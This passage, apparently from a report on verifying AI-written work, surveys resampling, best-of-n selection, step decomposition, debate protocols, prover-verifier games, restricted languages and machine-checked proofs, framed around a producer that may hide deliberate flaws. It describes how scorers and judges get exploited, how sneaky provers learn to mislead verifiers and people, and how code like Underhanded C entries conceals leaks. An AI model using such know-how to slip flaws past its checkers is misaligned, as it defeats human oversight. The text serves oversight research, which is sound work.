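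Drawing more answers from the same model does little to correct a wrong majority vote. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three open models on competition mathematics questions, taking a majority vote over 16 answers to each question. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 in only 43% of cases. Ma and Zhang then drew eight more answers and replaced the vote if at least five agreed on a different answer, which rarely happened. Having the same model write eight programs to compute the answer worked better, correcting 2.8 wrong votes per hundred questions and overturning 0.7 correct ones. When Ma and Zhang required six programs to agree, they corrected 2.6 wrong votes per hundred questions and overturned no correct ones.

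Asking for the work in a different form can therefore be more useful than asking again, but it doesn't guarantee that an error will show. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) shows a case where a model made the same mistake in a program and in a separately written formal condition for checking the program's output. A checker can also send the redraws to another model, though the two models may share errors. Tan and colleagues found that when one Qwen model repeated an error in every draw, a larger Llama model did the same on only 9.6% of those questions. That figure excludes questions where the Llama model made the mistake in only some draws.

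This evidence is discouraging for the log filter, because *q* is likely to be high for a habit as common as leaving out the end point. It may often be high for flaws that a model learned in training, too. Resampling works best on mistakes that the model usually avoids and on deliberate flaws that the producer inserts only occasionally.

### Choosing among the draws

Discarding a suspicious output and drawing again until one passes takes no human effort, but it changes which flaws remain. Let *a* be the chance that a draw is sound and passes the scorer, and *b* the chance that it is flawed and passes. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives that the checker needs 1/(*a* + *b*) attempts on average, and that

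P(accepted output is flawed) = *b* / (*a* + *b*),

however many attempts the checker allows.

Suppose 10% of draws are flawed, and the scorer passes 95% of sound draws and 20% of flawed ones. Then *a* is 0.855, *b* is 0.02, and 2.3% of accepted outputs are flawed. This is well below the original 10%, but the scorer has missed every flaw that remains, and further draws won't remove them. If the producer puts the flaw in every draw, *a* is zero, and the checker will reject four draws on average before accepting a flawed one. It is safer to limit the number of attempts and have someone inspect the task after several rejections.

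*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives a good reason to limit the number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues had models write programs until one passed a standard set of tests, then ran a much larger set to check whether that program was correct. Tasks that needed many attempts tended to be harder, so the programs that finally passed were more often wrong. When a wrong program counted as a loss, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even ignoring the compute they used. It could be zero for weak models when the loss was large. The models tested are old, but the reason for the limit doesn't depend on their age.

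A checker who draws a fixed number of outputs, *n*, and keeps the least suspicious one is using best-of-*n* selection. This normally improves the result while *n* is small. But suppose one output in a hundred contains a flaw so well hidden that the scorer rates that output cleaner than any sound one. The checker will then accept a flawed output whenever one is among the draws, so the chance of accepting one rises from 1% with one draw to nearly 10% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

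Experiments with imperfect scorers show the same effect. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which the scorer's training labels contained 25% noise, about as much as people disagree when they label real answers. Choosing among more than 16 draws then made the answers worse. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small Llama model answer school mathematics problems and kept the answer that a scoring model rated highest. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 draws. On a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

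These experiments measured ordinary mistakes in answers. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question of hidden flaws. A model proposed several actions for a simulated robot, and a scorer predicted which of them would break a safety rule. The researchers deliberately added errors to these predictions. In one test, they rejected every action that the scorer predicted to be unsafe and kept the most useful of the rest. The number of times this rule chose an unsafe action still rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. Some of that rise may come from situations where none of the first five candidates looked safe, because the rule chose nothing when it had only those five.

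In a broader test that weighed safety against usefulness, going from one candidate to 75 still reduced the share of runs with a safety violation, from 10.3% to 9.1%. With a perfect scorer, the share would have fallen to 4.5%, so the faulty scorers gave about a fifth of the possible improvement.

One remedy is to stop increasing *n* before selection starts to do harm. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, average true quality changes direction at most once as *n* grows. A checker can therefore look for the best *n* on a sample of work whose true quality is known. That *n* may not suit flaws missing from the sample, such as deliberate ones.

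Yu and colleagues lowered the scores of answers that looked unusual to the scoring model, and accuracy on the school problems then stayed at 81.1% with 512 draws. This wouldn't help with the missing end point, which looks ordinary. Khattar and colleagues chose among the draws at random, giving higher-scoring draws better odds, so that one overrated draw wouldn't always win. This cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2% of runs for one kind of scorer error, but no single setting worked best for every kind. A checker can avoid the selection problem by using the draws for comparison instead and sending any difference that matters to a person.

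## Decomposition into steps that can be checked

When two versions of a program disagree, someone still has to find the cause, which can take a long time in a large program. Decomposition narrows the search by splitting the task before the work begins. Each step has stated inputs, a stated output and its own check. The checker also tests each join, where one step's output becomes another's input, and accepts the whole only if every step and every join passes.

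The log filter could have two steps. The first reads the investigator's request and works out a start time and an end time, and the second selects the entries between them. Suppose the first step's description includes both times in the range, but the second step's description excludes the end time, as is common in programming. Each step matches its own description and passes its check, but the filter still drops the entry stamped 17:00:00. To catch this, the first step's output has to specify whether the range includes the end time, and a check across both steps has to compare that with what the second step does.

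The split itself can also be wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) defines a valid split as one where, whenever every part has the right answer, the rule that combines the parts returns the right answer for the whole. People should be able to confirm this easily, so the rule may reject a split that is valid but hard to verify.

### How small error rates add up

If each of *n* steps is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and any error ruins the result, then

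P(the whole is right) = *p*^*n*.

If each step succeeds with probability *p* = 0.999, all of 1,000 steps succeed about 37% of the time, and all of 10,000 steps succeed about once in 22,000 attempts. To get 1,000 steps right 95% of the time without checking them, the producer could make no more than about one error per 19,500 steps.

Checking each step makes a long task much more likely to succeed. Suppose the check catches 90% of wrong steps and the producer then redoes those correctly. The error rate per step falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, and a 1,000-step task succeeds 90% of the time. If the check catches 99% of wrong steps, the task succeeds 99% of the time.

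False alarms add up in the same way. If the check wrongly flags 1% of sound steps, a flawless piece of work with 1,000 steps will get about ten flags, and almost never none. Reviewers should therefore respond to a flag by looking more closely at that step rather than rejecting the whole work.

### A million steps without an error

The longest demonstration so far uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. The player can use a third peg as a stopover but may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models that wrote out the whole solution in one go had rarely solved puzzles with more than about six disks.

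*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that completed a puzzle without a wrong move by giving each move to a separate call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. MAKER sampled answers for each move until one had three more votes than any other. It also discarded answers that were too long or wrongly formatted. About one in ten of the long answers was wrong, compared with roughly one in a thousand of the shorter ones.

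The voting worked because it happened at every step. In Meyerson and colleagues' formula, each step has a single competing wrong answer. With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, a million steps would practically never all succeed without voting. Requiring a lead of two votes at each step gives a 35% chance that they all succeed, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But if each call makes several moves and the vote covers the whole batch, the expected cost rises exponentially with batch size, because every move in the batch must be right.

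Some errors were correlated. The first two answers were both wrong on more steps than chance would explain, and one step took 18 rounds of voting to settle. Discarding the malformed answers reduced the number of these double errors. A single step on which the model produced a wrong move more often than the right one could still have ruined the run, however many votes the system took.

Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the strategy and the division of the task into steps, and every move had one right answer that a program could match exactly. The experiment is good evidence that local voting can remove random slips from a long routine task, but not that models can find a good way to divide one. A million votes would not have revealed a mistake in the supplied strategy. In a preliminary extension, models proposed and voted on ways to split up the multiplication of large numbers, with results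 that Meyerson and colleagues call promising.

### Finding the first wrong step

The steps in most work are less uniform than those in a puzzle, so the checker has to judge a written argument. Researchers first studied this kind of checking as a question about training. Outcome supervision rewards a model for reaching the right final answer, even through a faulty derivation, while process supervision rewards each correct step. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, credit Lightman and colleagues with establishing that labels on individual steps are a stronger training signal than labels on final answers.

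Step labels take a lot of expert work, but they still seem to help models find errors. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares several models on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can identify the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and sound solutions, so a model that flags everything scores zero. A model trained with large-scale step supervision did best, while one trained on automatically generated substitutes for step labels did very badly.

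Yeadon and colleagues ran a harder test with genuine mistakes. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 237 numbered solutions to 79 difficult physics questions. Physicists and AI models found false steps in 107 of the solutions and labelled the first one in each. Eight models then read the solutions and looked for the first false step. The basic version of the test didn't give them the correct answer, while some other versions gave them either the correct answer or a false one.

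When they weren't given the answer, the eight models named the exact first false step in only 26% of the flawed solutions on average. They varied a lot in how well they detected that a solution was flawed, and the best, Claude Fable 5, flagged 73% of the flawed solutions and 4% of the sound ones. Part of the difficulty is the task itself, since physicists in a pilot study agreed on the exact step only 43% of the time.

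Telling the models the correct answer helped them mainly when the solution had reached a wrong answer. It brought no improvement on the 24 solutions that contained an error but still reached the right answer. In one of these, the solver correctly said that fitting a mute lowers a violin's resonance frequency, but supported this with an argument about amplitude. Most of the 24 errors were less serious, and only two undermined the argument for the answer. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the solutions with wrong answers when it had no reference answer, but only 19% when the researchers presented each solution's own wrong answer as the correct one. A checker should therefore not rely on a reference answer that may share the producer's mistake.

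The models did slightly worse when they judged one step at a time, seeing the solution only up to that step. Their share of exact hits fell from 26% to 20%. Yeadon and colleagues caution that this setup changed several things at once, because it hid the later steps and gave each model many more chances to raise a false alarm.

In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), the strongest models mostly scored between 60 and 65 out of 100 at judging proofs written by other models. Their main weakness was accepting flawed proofs, and they sometimes reached the correct verdict for the wrong reasons.

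### Rewriting the work so that each step stands alone

Splitting a text into steps can separate a step from the context a checker needs to judge it. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, avoid this by having a model rewrite a proof as modules. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the proof connecting them, and names the other modules whose conclusions it uses. No module may depend on its own conclusion, either directly or through other modules. Mathematicians use a similar graph of how theorems depend on each other to plan the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

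A model then checks each module separately, taking the conclusions it uses from other modules as given but checking that it meets the conditions for using them. In one competition proof, an early module showed only that a set couldn't contain both a number and its negative. A later module used this as if all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. With the two statements side by side, the model detected the difference.

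On 200 AI-written competition proofs, this method and a model reading the whole proof both found roughly 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs, but this method raised 28% fewer false alarms. Its advantage was larger on research mathematics. In 16 proofs where referees had identified 24 errors, a single run found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for whole-proof reading, and about three-quarters of the errors reported by either method were genuine. But on 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs. Those runs used GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, so stronger models may do better.

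Barkallah and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately. Checking each original step on its own, with or without the rest of the solution in view, worked less well than the full method. Having one model read the whole rewritten proof already worked better than reading the original. Much of the benefit therefore comes from stating every premise explicitly.

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, asks a model to write out each step in full and give the source of every statement. Results from outside the proof need a precise citation or a proof of their own. If the model can't complete a step, the step stays open and the proof doesn't pass. On 21 research-level proofs, this method rejected all ten invalid ones, while a reading of the whole proof caught eight. It also failed to approve three of the eleven valid proofs, because they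 relied on conventions that specialists in the field leave unstated. The sample is too small for reliable rates, but it suggests that strict step-level checking raises more false alarms unless the checker supplies the missing conventions.

### Debate as decomposition on demand

A checker who splits the work in advance has to check every step. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to check only the steps in dispute. One AI system defends a claim by breaking it into smaller claims, and a second system disputes one of them. The first system then breaks down the disputed claim, and the process repeats until the disputed claim is small enough for a person to judge. If each round halves the disputed part, 20 rounds reduce a calculation of a million steps to a single step.

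*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. A challenger says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. A defender traces the calculation, and the challenger disputes one call to a library (ready-made code). The defender cites the library's documentation, and the challenger replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up which version is installed.

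Experiments have given mixed results, and most used much shorter exchanges than this. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that early trials with human debaters didn't significantly improve the judges' accuracy, and that a later one succeeded with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. In their own experiment, they trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, its approval rose during training while the solutions got worse, because the solver had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

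When the same model also played a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when a program compared its answers with the correct ones. The gain is small, but accuracy also held up as training continued, which matters when nobody has the correct answers and so can't tell when to stop training. The critic also needed a word limit, because the judge favoured long criticisms and the critic won almost every debate without one. The judge assessed only the final answer, so the experiment doesn't show that debate exposes faulty reasoning behind a correct answer.

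### Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

Debate works if the challenger can tell which smaller claim is false. In 2020, Barnes described one way this can fail, now known as the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest defender splits a false claim into parts, one of which must be false, but neither side can tell which without an impractical amount of work.

A defender in a debate might claim that a large number is prime when it is the product of two secret primes. The defender divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that each contains no factor. A fast test proves that the number isn't prime, so both sides know that one of these claims is false, but the challenger would have to factor the number to find out which. If the challenger guesses wrong, the debate moves to a true claim and the defender wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments also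 arose in earlier experiments without anyone designing them.

To address this, they propose prover-estimator debate, which changes who has to find the mistake. The defender, called the prover, splits the claim into parts as before. The opponent, called the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true instead of picking a false one. The prover then has to pick a part whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that part, and a person judges the last one. If the prover named the right direction, it earns more the further off the probability was.

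In the example with the secret primes, the estimator gives the main claim a probability near zero and each interval a one-in-ten chance of containing the factor. The prover can't find the factor either, so it can't show that any of these probabilities is wrong. It will probably pick an interval without a factor, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. If it repeats the trick in the next round, the estimate is off by at most about 0.01. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw.

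### What the protocol proves

The result assumes that the person judges the last, smallest claim correctly and that an honest prover can answer every smaller claim in its own argument. It also assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't have a large effect on the whole. If each part's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ (rho) measures how fragile the argument is. For example, suppose a claim holds if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. A sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4.

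Under these assumptions, an honest prover can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d* + 1) over *d* rounds, whatever the estimator does. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ from one round to the next, so an honest prover who loses early rounds to a lying estimator can still come out ahead. For any prover, honest or not, some estimator can also ensure that

average payoff ≤ P(the prover's answer is right) / ρ^(*d* + 1) + η,

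where η (eta) is an error margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computing power. This limit holds even when the argument is unstable, so fragility can make the protocol reject a correct argument but doesn't help a false one. The computing power required grows exponentially with the number of parts in each split, so each split must be small. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently and had an error in its main theorem, which three of the authors found and corrected.

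The guarantee against a dishonest prover holds only on average over many questions. Li and colleagues later designed a protocol whose guarantee covers each individual question, and in which honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. The defender splits a claim into parts, and the challenger either wins by showing that the split is too fragile or picks a part at random using set probabilities. Suppose the defender says that two-thirds of the studies support a conclusion, but no more than half do. A random pick from the studies the defender counts as support then has at least a one in four chance of being a false claim. If the chance in each round is at least 1/ρ, the chance of reaching a false claim after *d* rounds is at least 1/ρ^*d*. With 99 parts per split, three rounds and ρ = 4, that is one in 64. About 190 repetitions would give a 95% chance of catching the flaw, in an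 argument that has 970,299 parts when fully written out.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box, only asking questions and receiving answers. In much code and mathematics, the whole argument fails if any one of its parts fails. In that case ρ equals the number of parts and ρ^*d* is the size of the full argument, so picking parts at random saves nothing over checking everything. Debate can still be efficient for such work, but only when the challenger knows where the flaw is, as it would if it suspected the comparison in the log filter.

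A producer can sometimes make an argument less fragile by supporting its conclusion in several ways. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring enough tests of a program that the set remains convincing even if any one test is doubtful. This helps with flaws that several tests would expose, but not with a flaw that only a single rare input can trigger.

### Training producers to write checkable work

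Another approach is to train the producer to write steps that a weaker checker can follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small verifier model to predict whether a solution was correct. They also trained "helpful" provers to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and "sneaky" ones to write incorrect solutions that fooled it. During training, the helpful provers became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool.

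People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful provers' solutions but worse at judging the sneaky provers' solutions, so the same training produced a model that was better at misleading people. The method therefore depends on knowing which kind of prover wrote the work.

Later training methods still use an opponent, such as the critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. Li and colleagues mention another example, a large mathematics project from 2025 in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. Barkallah and colleagues suggest training models to write proofs as separate modules from the start, which would avoid mistakes in rewriting them later.

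### What it costs and what gets through

Decomposition multiplies the number of calls to a model. MAKER made at least three for every move, or more than three million in total. Each call can be short, though, and a small model may be enough. Barkallah and colleagues found that the amount of text in each check stayed about the same as proofs got longer, so the total amount of checking grows roughly in proportion to the length of the work. Designing the split also takes effort, which is most worthwhile when many tasks can use the same split.

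The way a task is split into steps can be flawed even if every step is correct. If the plan for the log filter has no step for entries from a second server, checking the individual steps will not reveal the omission. Someone other than the producer should therefore compare the split with the original request before approving it. This matters even more for deliberate flaws, because a producer that chooses the split can choose one that makes a flaw hard to locate.

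Joins between steps also fail in practice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces errors in long runs by AI agents, including 44 failed runs in which a verification step had approved something wrong. Six of these errors began when one agent handed corrupted information to another, and two began with a flawed task description. Most of the rest began with wrong decisions or invented facts. In 72% of all failed runs, the record contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Checking each step against the earlier record as well as its own description could therefore catch many errors with little extra work.

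Small mismatches at joins can also add up. *GenOS* (Priami, 2026) studies chains of steps in which each step should treat certain inputs as equivalent, such as two wordings of the same request. A step's defect is the most its behaviour can differ between equivalent inputs. Priami proves that, for two equivalent requests, the difference at the end of the chain is at most the sum of these defects. With 1,000 steps and a defect of 0.001 each, this bound is 1, which is too large to guarantee anything. A final check that never accepts bad work would solve the problem however the steps behaved, but nobody has such a check for most work.

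Harm can also be spread over steps that each look sound. If a financial forecast has 100 steps and each may be off by 0.1%, errors that all point upward make the result about 10% too high, although every step passes. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that small biases within the permitted error can add up in a similar way over many rounds of debate. A checker can look for errors that keep pointing in the same direction, but this requires comparing steps that the decomposition was meant to keep separate.

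## Restricted languages that leave less room for hidden flaws

Splitting work into steps gives the checker smaller pieces to examine, but each piece can still contain any flaw the programming language allows. A restricted language leaves out the constructions in which a whole class of flaws occurs. A program called an enforcer rejects any work that breaks the restrictions. The enforcer is often part of the compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run.

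The enforcer checks whether a program follows rules strict enough to exclude that class of flaw. It also rejects sound programs that break the rules. In return, ruling out the whole class takes little more than computing time, even in a long program. A producer who wants to get such a flaw through has to find a mistake in the enforcer or a way around it.

### How much room an unrestricted language leaves

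The C programming language, which many operating systems still use, gives programmers almost direct control of the computer's memory. In the Underhanded C Contest, entrants write C programs that look innocent but do something harmful. The 2008 task was to black out a rectangle in an image so that someone could later recover part of what the rectangle hid. That year's contest received more than 100 entries (Craver, 2009, *2008 Winners*).

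John Meacham won with 55 simple lines of code. His program used an image format that stores brightness as numbers in text, and it replaced every digit inside the rectangle with a zero. A dark spot became "0" and a bright one "000". Both look black on a screen, but the number of zeros still shows roughly how bright each spot was. Meacham said he had an innocent excuse for working digit by digit, because a version that didn't leak would have been more complicated or had more bugs.

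Christiano cited this contest because its tricks are easy to follow once someone explains them, but programmers disagree about whether a checker would find them unaided. Some think ordinary testing and compiler warnings would catch nearly every entry, while others say that mistakes like these often get past both in C. Meacham's program passes a test that looks only at the finished picture. A tester could expose the flaw by taking two images that differ only inside the rectangle, blacking it out in both and comparing the resulting files. But only a tester who already knew that the output must not depend on the hidden part would think to do this.

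A restricted language that confines each memory access to the block it belongs to would have stopped the other two prize-winners, even if no one had suspected them. The second-placed program wrote past the end of a small block of memory. The third-placed program saved twice as much data as the blacked-out picture contained, so the file also included the original picture, which came next in memory. The same language would accept Meacham's program, in which every operation is legal. Readable code can also hide a flaw. *2009 Winners!* (Craver, 2013) describes a runner-up in the next contest that used a visual trick to hide its flaw in 71 very readable lines.

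### The main kinds of restriction

Memory-safe languages stop a program from reading or writing outside the memory it holds, and from using memory after freeing it. Java and Python do this mostly while the program runs. Rust's compiler rejects code that might use freed memory before that code can run, and it adds checks on array limits that take place at run time.

Types can exclude other mistakes. A type specifies what kind of value something is and what code may do with it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), gives the example of locks, which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. C programmers sometimes forget to take a lock. In the kernel's Rust code, the compiler rejects any attempt to reach the protected data except through the lock, Root.cz reports in *Rust zachrání Linux před umělou inteligencí, říká Greg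 Kroah-Hartman*.

A type for time periods would help with the log filter. Someone writes the rule for the end time once, inside the type, and every program that tests whether an entry falls within a period uses it. If forty parts of the company's software make such comparisons, the checker examines one rule instead of forty, although a program must also search for code that bypasses the type. With separate types for periods that include the end time and periods that exclude it, the compiler would also reject a mismatch between two steps of the filter. But no type can determine which kind of period the investigator wanted.

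Some critical software is written in a subset of an existing language. SPARK, a subset of Ada, restricts features that make code hard to analyse, such as functions with hidden side effects. Tools can then prove that no calculation exceeds the range of its number type and that no access falls outside an array. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) found both kinds of error in AI-written programs, in a benchmark called *PROBE* that is unrelated to the bug-finding test of the same name.

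A language can also avoid the difficulty in Wentworth's halting example by accepting only programs that a checker can easily show will halt. Linux does this for eBPF, a system that lets users add small programs to the kernel. *Keel* (2026) explains that before the kernel loads a program, a component called the verifier checks that it is memory-safe and halts on every input. Many proof languages also require functions to halt.

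In a declarative query language such as SQL, the user describes the records they want and the database works out how to find them. The log filter then becomes a single condition on the time stamp, with no loops or memory handling to inspect. SQL's BETWEEN includes both ends of the range, which is what this investigator wants, so the most natural query returns the right list. An investigator who wanted to leave out the end time would get a wrong list from the same query, with no warning.

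A checker can also restrict what a component may reach. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Formal CHERI* (2022) describes a processor design that does this in hardware. CHERI stores each memory address with the limits of the area the code may use, and code can't forge these combined values. The design also lets programmers divide software into compartments, so that a flaw in one does less damage to the others. Existing C and C++ programs need few changes to run on it.

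### What Google measured on Android

The best evidence on memory-safe languages comes from Android, where Google has been writing new code in Rust. Reported memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). In *Rust in Android*, Vander Stoep (2025) reports that memory-safety vulnerabilities fell below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025, and he gives 70% as the usual share for the industry.

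Vander Stoep, who works on Android at Google, also compared the languages by vulnerabilities per line of code. In about 5 million lines of Rust, Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, which it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, against about 1,000 per million in Android's older C and C++ code. An estimate based on one vulnerability is rough, but luck doesn't explain the difference. Even if the true density were one per million lines, Google would have had only a 4% chance of finding one or none. More seriously, people have had longer to search the older code, so the exact ratio is doubtful, though it would take a very large number of undiscovered flaws in the Rust code to close the gap.

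Rust also reduced the work of checking. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review. Google had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Many of the same developers work in both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, although teams may have used Rust for different kinds of task. These figures are for Android development as a whole, not just AI-written code.

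A restricted language does not protect code that nobody has rewritten in it. In November 2026, Google fixed a critical flaw in C++ code that makes preview images. The flaw allowed a program to write past the end of a block of memory. The component dates to 2017, according to Cybernews' *Google patches massive Android flaw* (2026).

### What restriction costs

The most direct drawback of restricted languages is that they reject some sound programs. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 changes that developers in popular eBPF projects had made to get safe programs past the verifier. In 27 cases the developers split a program into smaller ones, and the developers of another system had to divide theirs into seven. Each split adds a connection between programs that can fail, so a restriction that prevents one class of flaw can make another more likely.

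Some safe languages are slow. Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) found in *PerfArena* that, on one demanding benchmark, the median Python program took about 51 times as long as the median C++ program. Memory safety accounts for only part of that difference. Rust avoids much of the slowdown from memory safety because its compiler does most of the checking before the program runs.

Rewriting old software takes a lot of work and can introduce new flaws. Google has concentrated on new code, and Kroah-Hartman doesn't propose rewriting the whole Linux kernel. AI systems may make rewriting more practical. *Heimdall* (2026) describes a system that translates eBPF programs from C into Rust, then uses a program to check that only deliberate repairs have changed their behaviour. In 115 programs, the system found and fixed 137 places where the code ignored a possible error report from the kernel.

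AI models may also write worse code in languages that appear less often in their training data. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) counts 21.5 million public code repositories in Python, 155,000 in Haskell and 22,200 in Racket. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos found that models did better in Python, C++ and Java than in C and Rust, and that small models had particular trouble with Rust. *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026) reports relatively weak results in OCaml, also a less common language, although its tasks differed from those in the studies of popular languages.

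The models in Nogueira, Vieira and Campos's test, such as GPT-4.1-mini, are well behind current ones. Rua and colleagues found that 12 of 13 recent models solved more than 90% of a set of 99 problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved 99.7%. But they tested only seven common languages, which didn't include Rust or Ada, so the results don't show how much of the loss in rarer languages remains. The kind of failure also matters to a checker. When the compiler rejects a Rust program, the producer can read the error message and try again, and this kind of feedback consistently helped in Nogueira, Vieira and Campos's test. A C program with a hidden memory flaw, however, may compile and pass its tests.

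### Flaws in the enforcer

A restriction protects the user only if the tool that enforces it works correctly. In December 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had found more than 100 bugs in the eBPF verifier and several dozen problems in the part of the Rust compiler that handles types. The researchers used a method they call informal correctness proofs, which also did well on a benchmark of known bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes one case in which the compiler accepted a program written entirely in safe Rust that used freed memory, an error that safe Rust is supposed to prevent. Rust's maintainers were working on a fix when Anthropic published the report.

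The count of 100 probably overstates the number of ways past the verifier, because a bug can also make it reject sound programs. Still, each real gap affects every program that relies on the same enforcer. Accidental flaws will seldom get through such a gap, so the Android figures can be good even though the compiler has bugs. A producer inserting flaws deliberately would look for gaps, and Anthropic's results show that current models can find them from the source code.

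When a single program enforces a language's restrictions, people can concentrate their checking on it, and each repair protects every program it examines. This works best when the enforcer is small. The eBPF verifier has grown complicated partly because it tries to accept more of the programs that are safe. Researchers built an extension that lets programmers supply a proof of safety when the verifier can't confirm it, but *Keel* reports 13 previously unknown bugs in the part of the kernel that checks those proofs, some of which could lead it to accept unsafe programs.

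The enforcer's guarantee also depends on what happens after it accepts a program. The kernel translates an accepted eBPF program into machine code and runs it alongside other parts of the system. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) finds that many practical risks arise at this stage, for example when two operations interfere with each other. The translator and the kernel functions that the program calls are therefore part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold.

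### What a restricted language still allows

Most practical languages let programmers bypass some of their restrictions. Rust programmers can mark a block of code as unsafe, which permits some operations that the compiler can't check. Vander Stoep explains that an operating system needs such code to control hardware and call programs in other languages. Google's one near miss was in unsafe Rust, and a protective feature of Android's memory system would have kept attackers from exploiting it. In *Memory Corruption Vulnerability in Linux "Memory Safe" Rust Code*, Lunduke reports another flaw in an unsafe block, this time in the Linux kernel.

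About 4% of Android's Rust code, roughly 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. At the vulnerability density of the old C and C++ code, those lines alone would contain about 200 vulnerabilities, but Google had found one. Programmers take more care with these blocks, and most of Rust's checks still apply inside them. A program can also list every unsafe block, so reviewers know where to focus. For AI-written work, a checker can forbid the producer from using unsafe blocks, as *Heimdall* does, so that the few necessary ones are written by people or kept in separately reviewed libraries.

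Flaws that break no rule of the language are harder to catch. *Heimdall* lists nine classes of bug that the eBPF verifier accepts, and its system found nine real examples in existing programs, eight of which the developers have acknowledged and fixed. In one class, a program passes on a record without filling in every field. Rust's compiler rejects such records, so using Rust as well catches bugs that the verifier misses. Neither the verifier nor Rust's compiler rejects the log filter's wrong comparison.

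Permitted operations can also be harmful in combination. A component that may both read the access log and send messages can send the log to an outsider. Giving the two permissions to separate components prevents this, as long as the first can't pass the log to the second. A filter that may only read the log and return a list can't alter the log or send it anywhere, but it can still leave out an entry that somebody wants to hide.

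## Machine-checked proofs and what they cost

A restricted language rules out the same classes of flaw in every program, but the log filter's wrong comparison isn't in any of those classes. To rule it out, someone has to state what the filter must do, and the producer has to prove that its code does this for every possible log. Such proofs used to take experts years, so people mostly reserved them for small, critical programs. In 2026, AI systems began writing millions of lines of them.

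A person first approves a specification written in a formal language, which is precise enough for a computer to process. The producer then writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification. Finally, a proof kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

The kernel checks only the finished proof, so nobody has to trust the producer or know how it found the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses for language models. If a model makes up nonsense, the kernel rejects it and the model tries again. A kernel without bugs never accepts an invalid proof, however many times the model tries. Repeated attempts are risky with a fallible scorer, because each one is another chance to fool it.

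### Proving that the log filter is right

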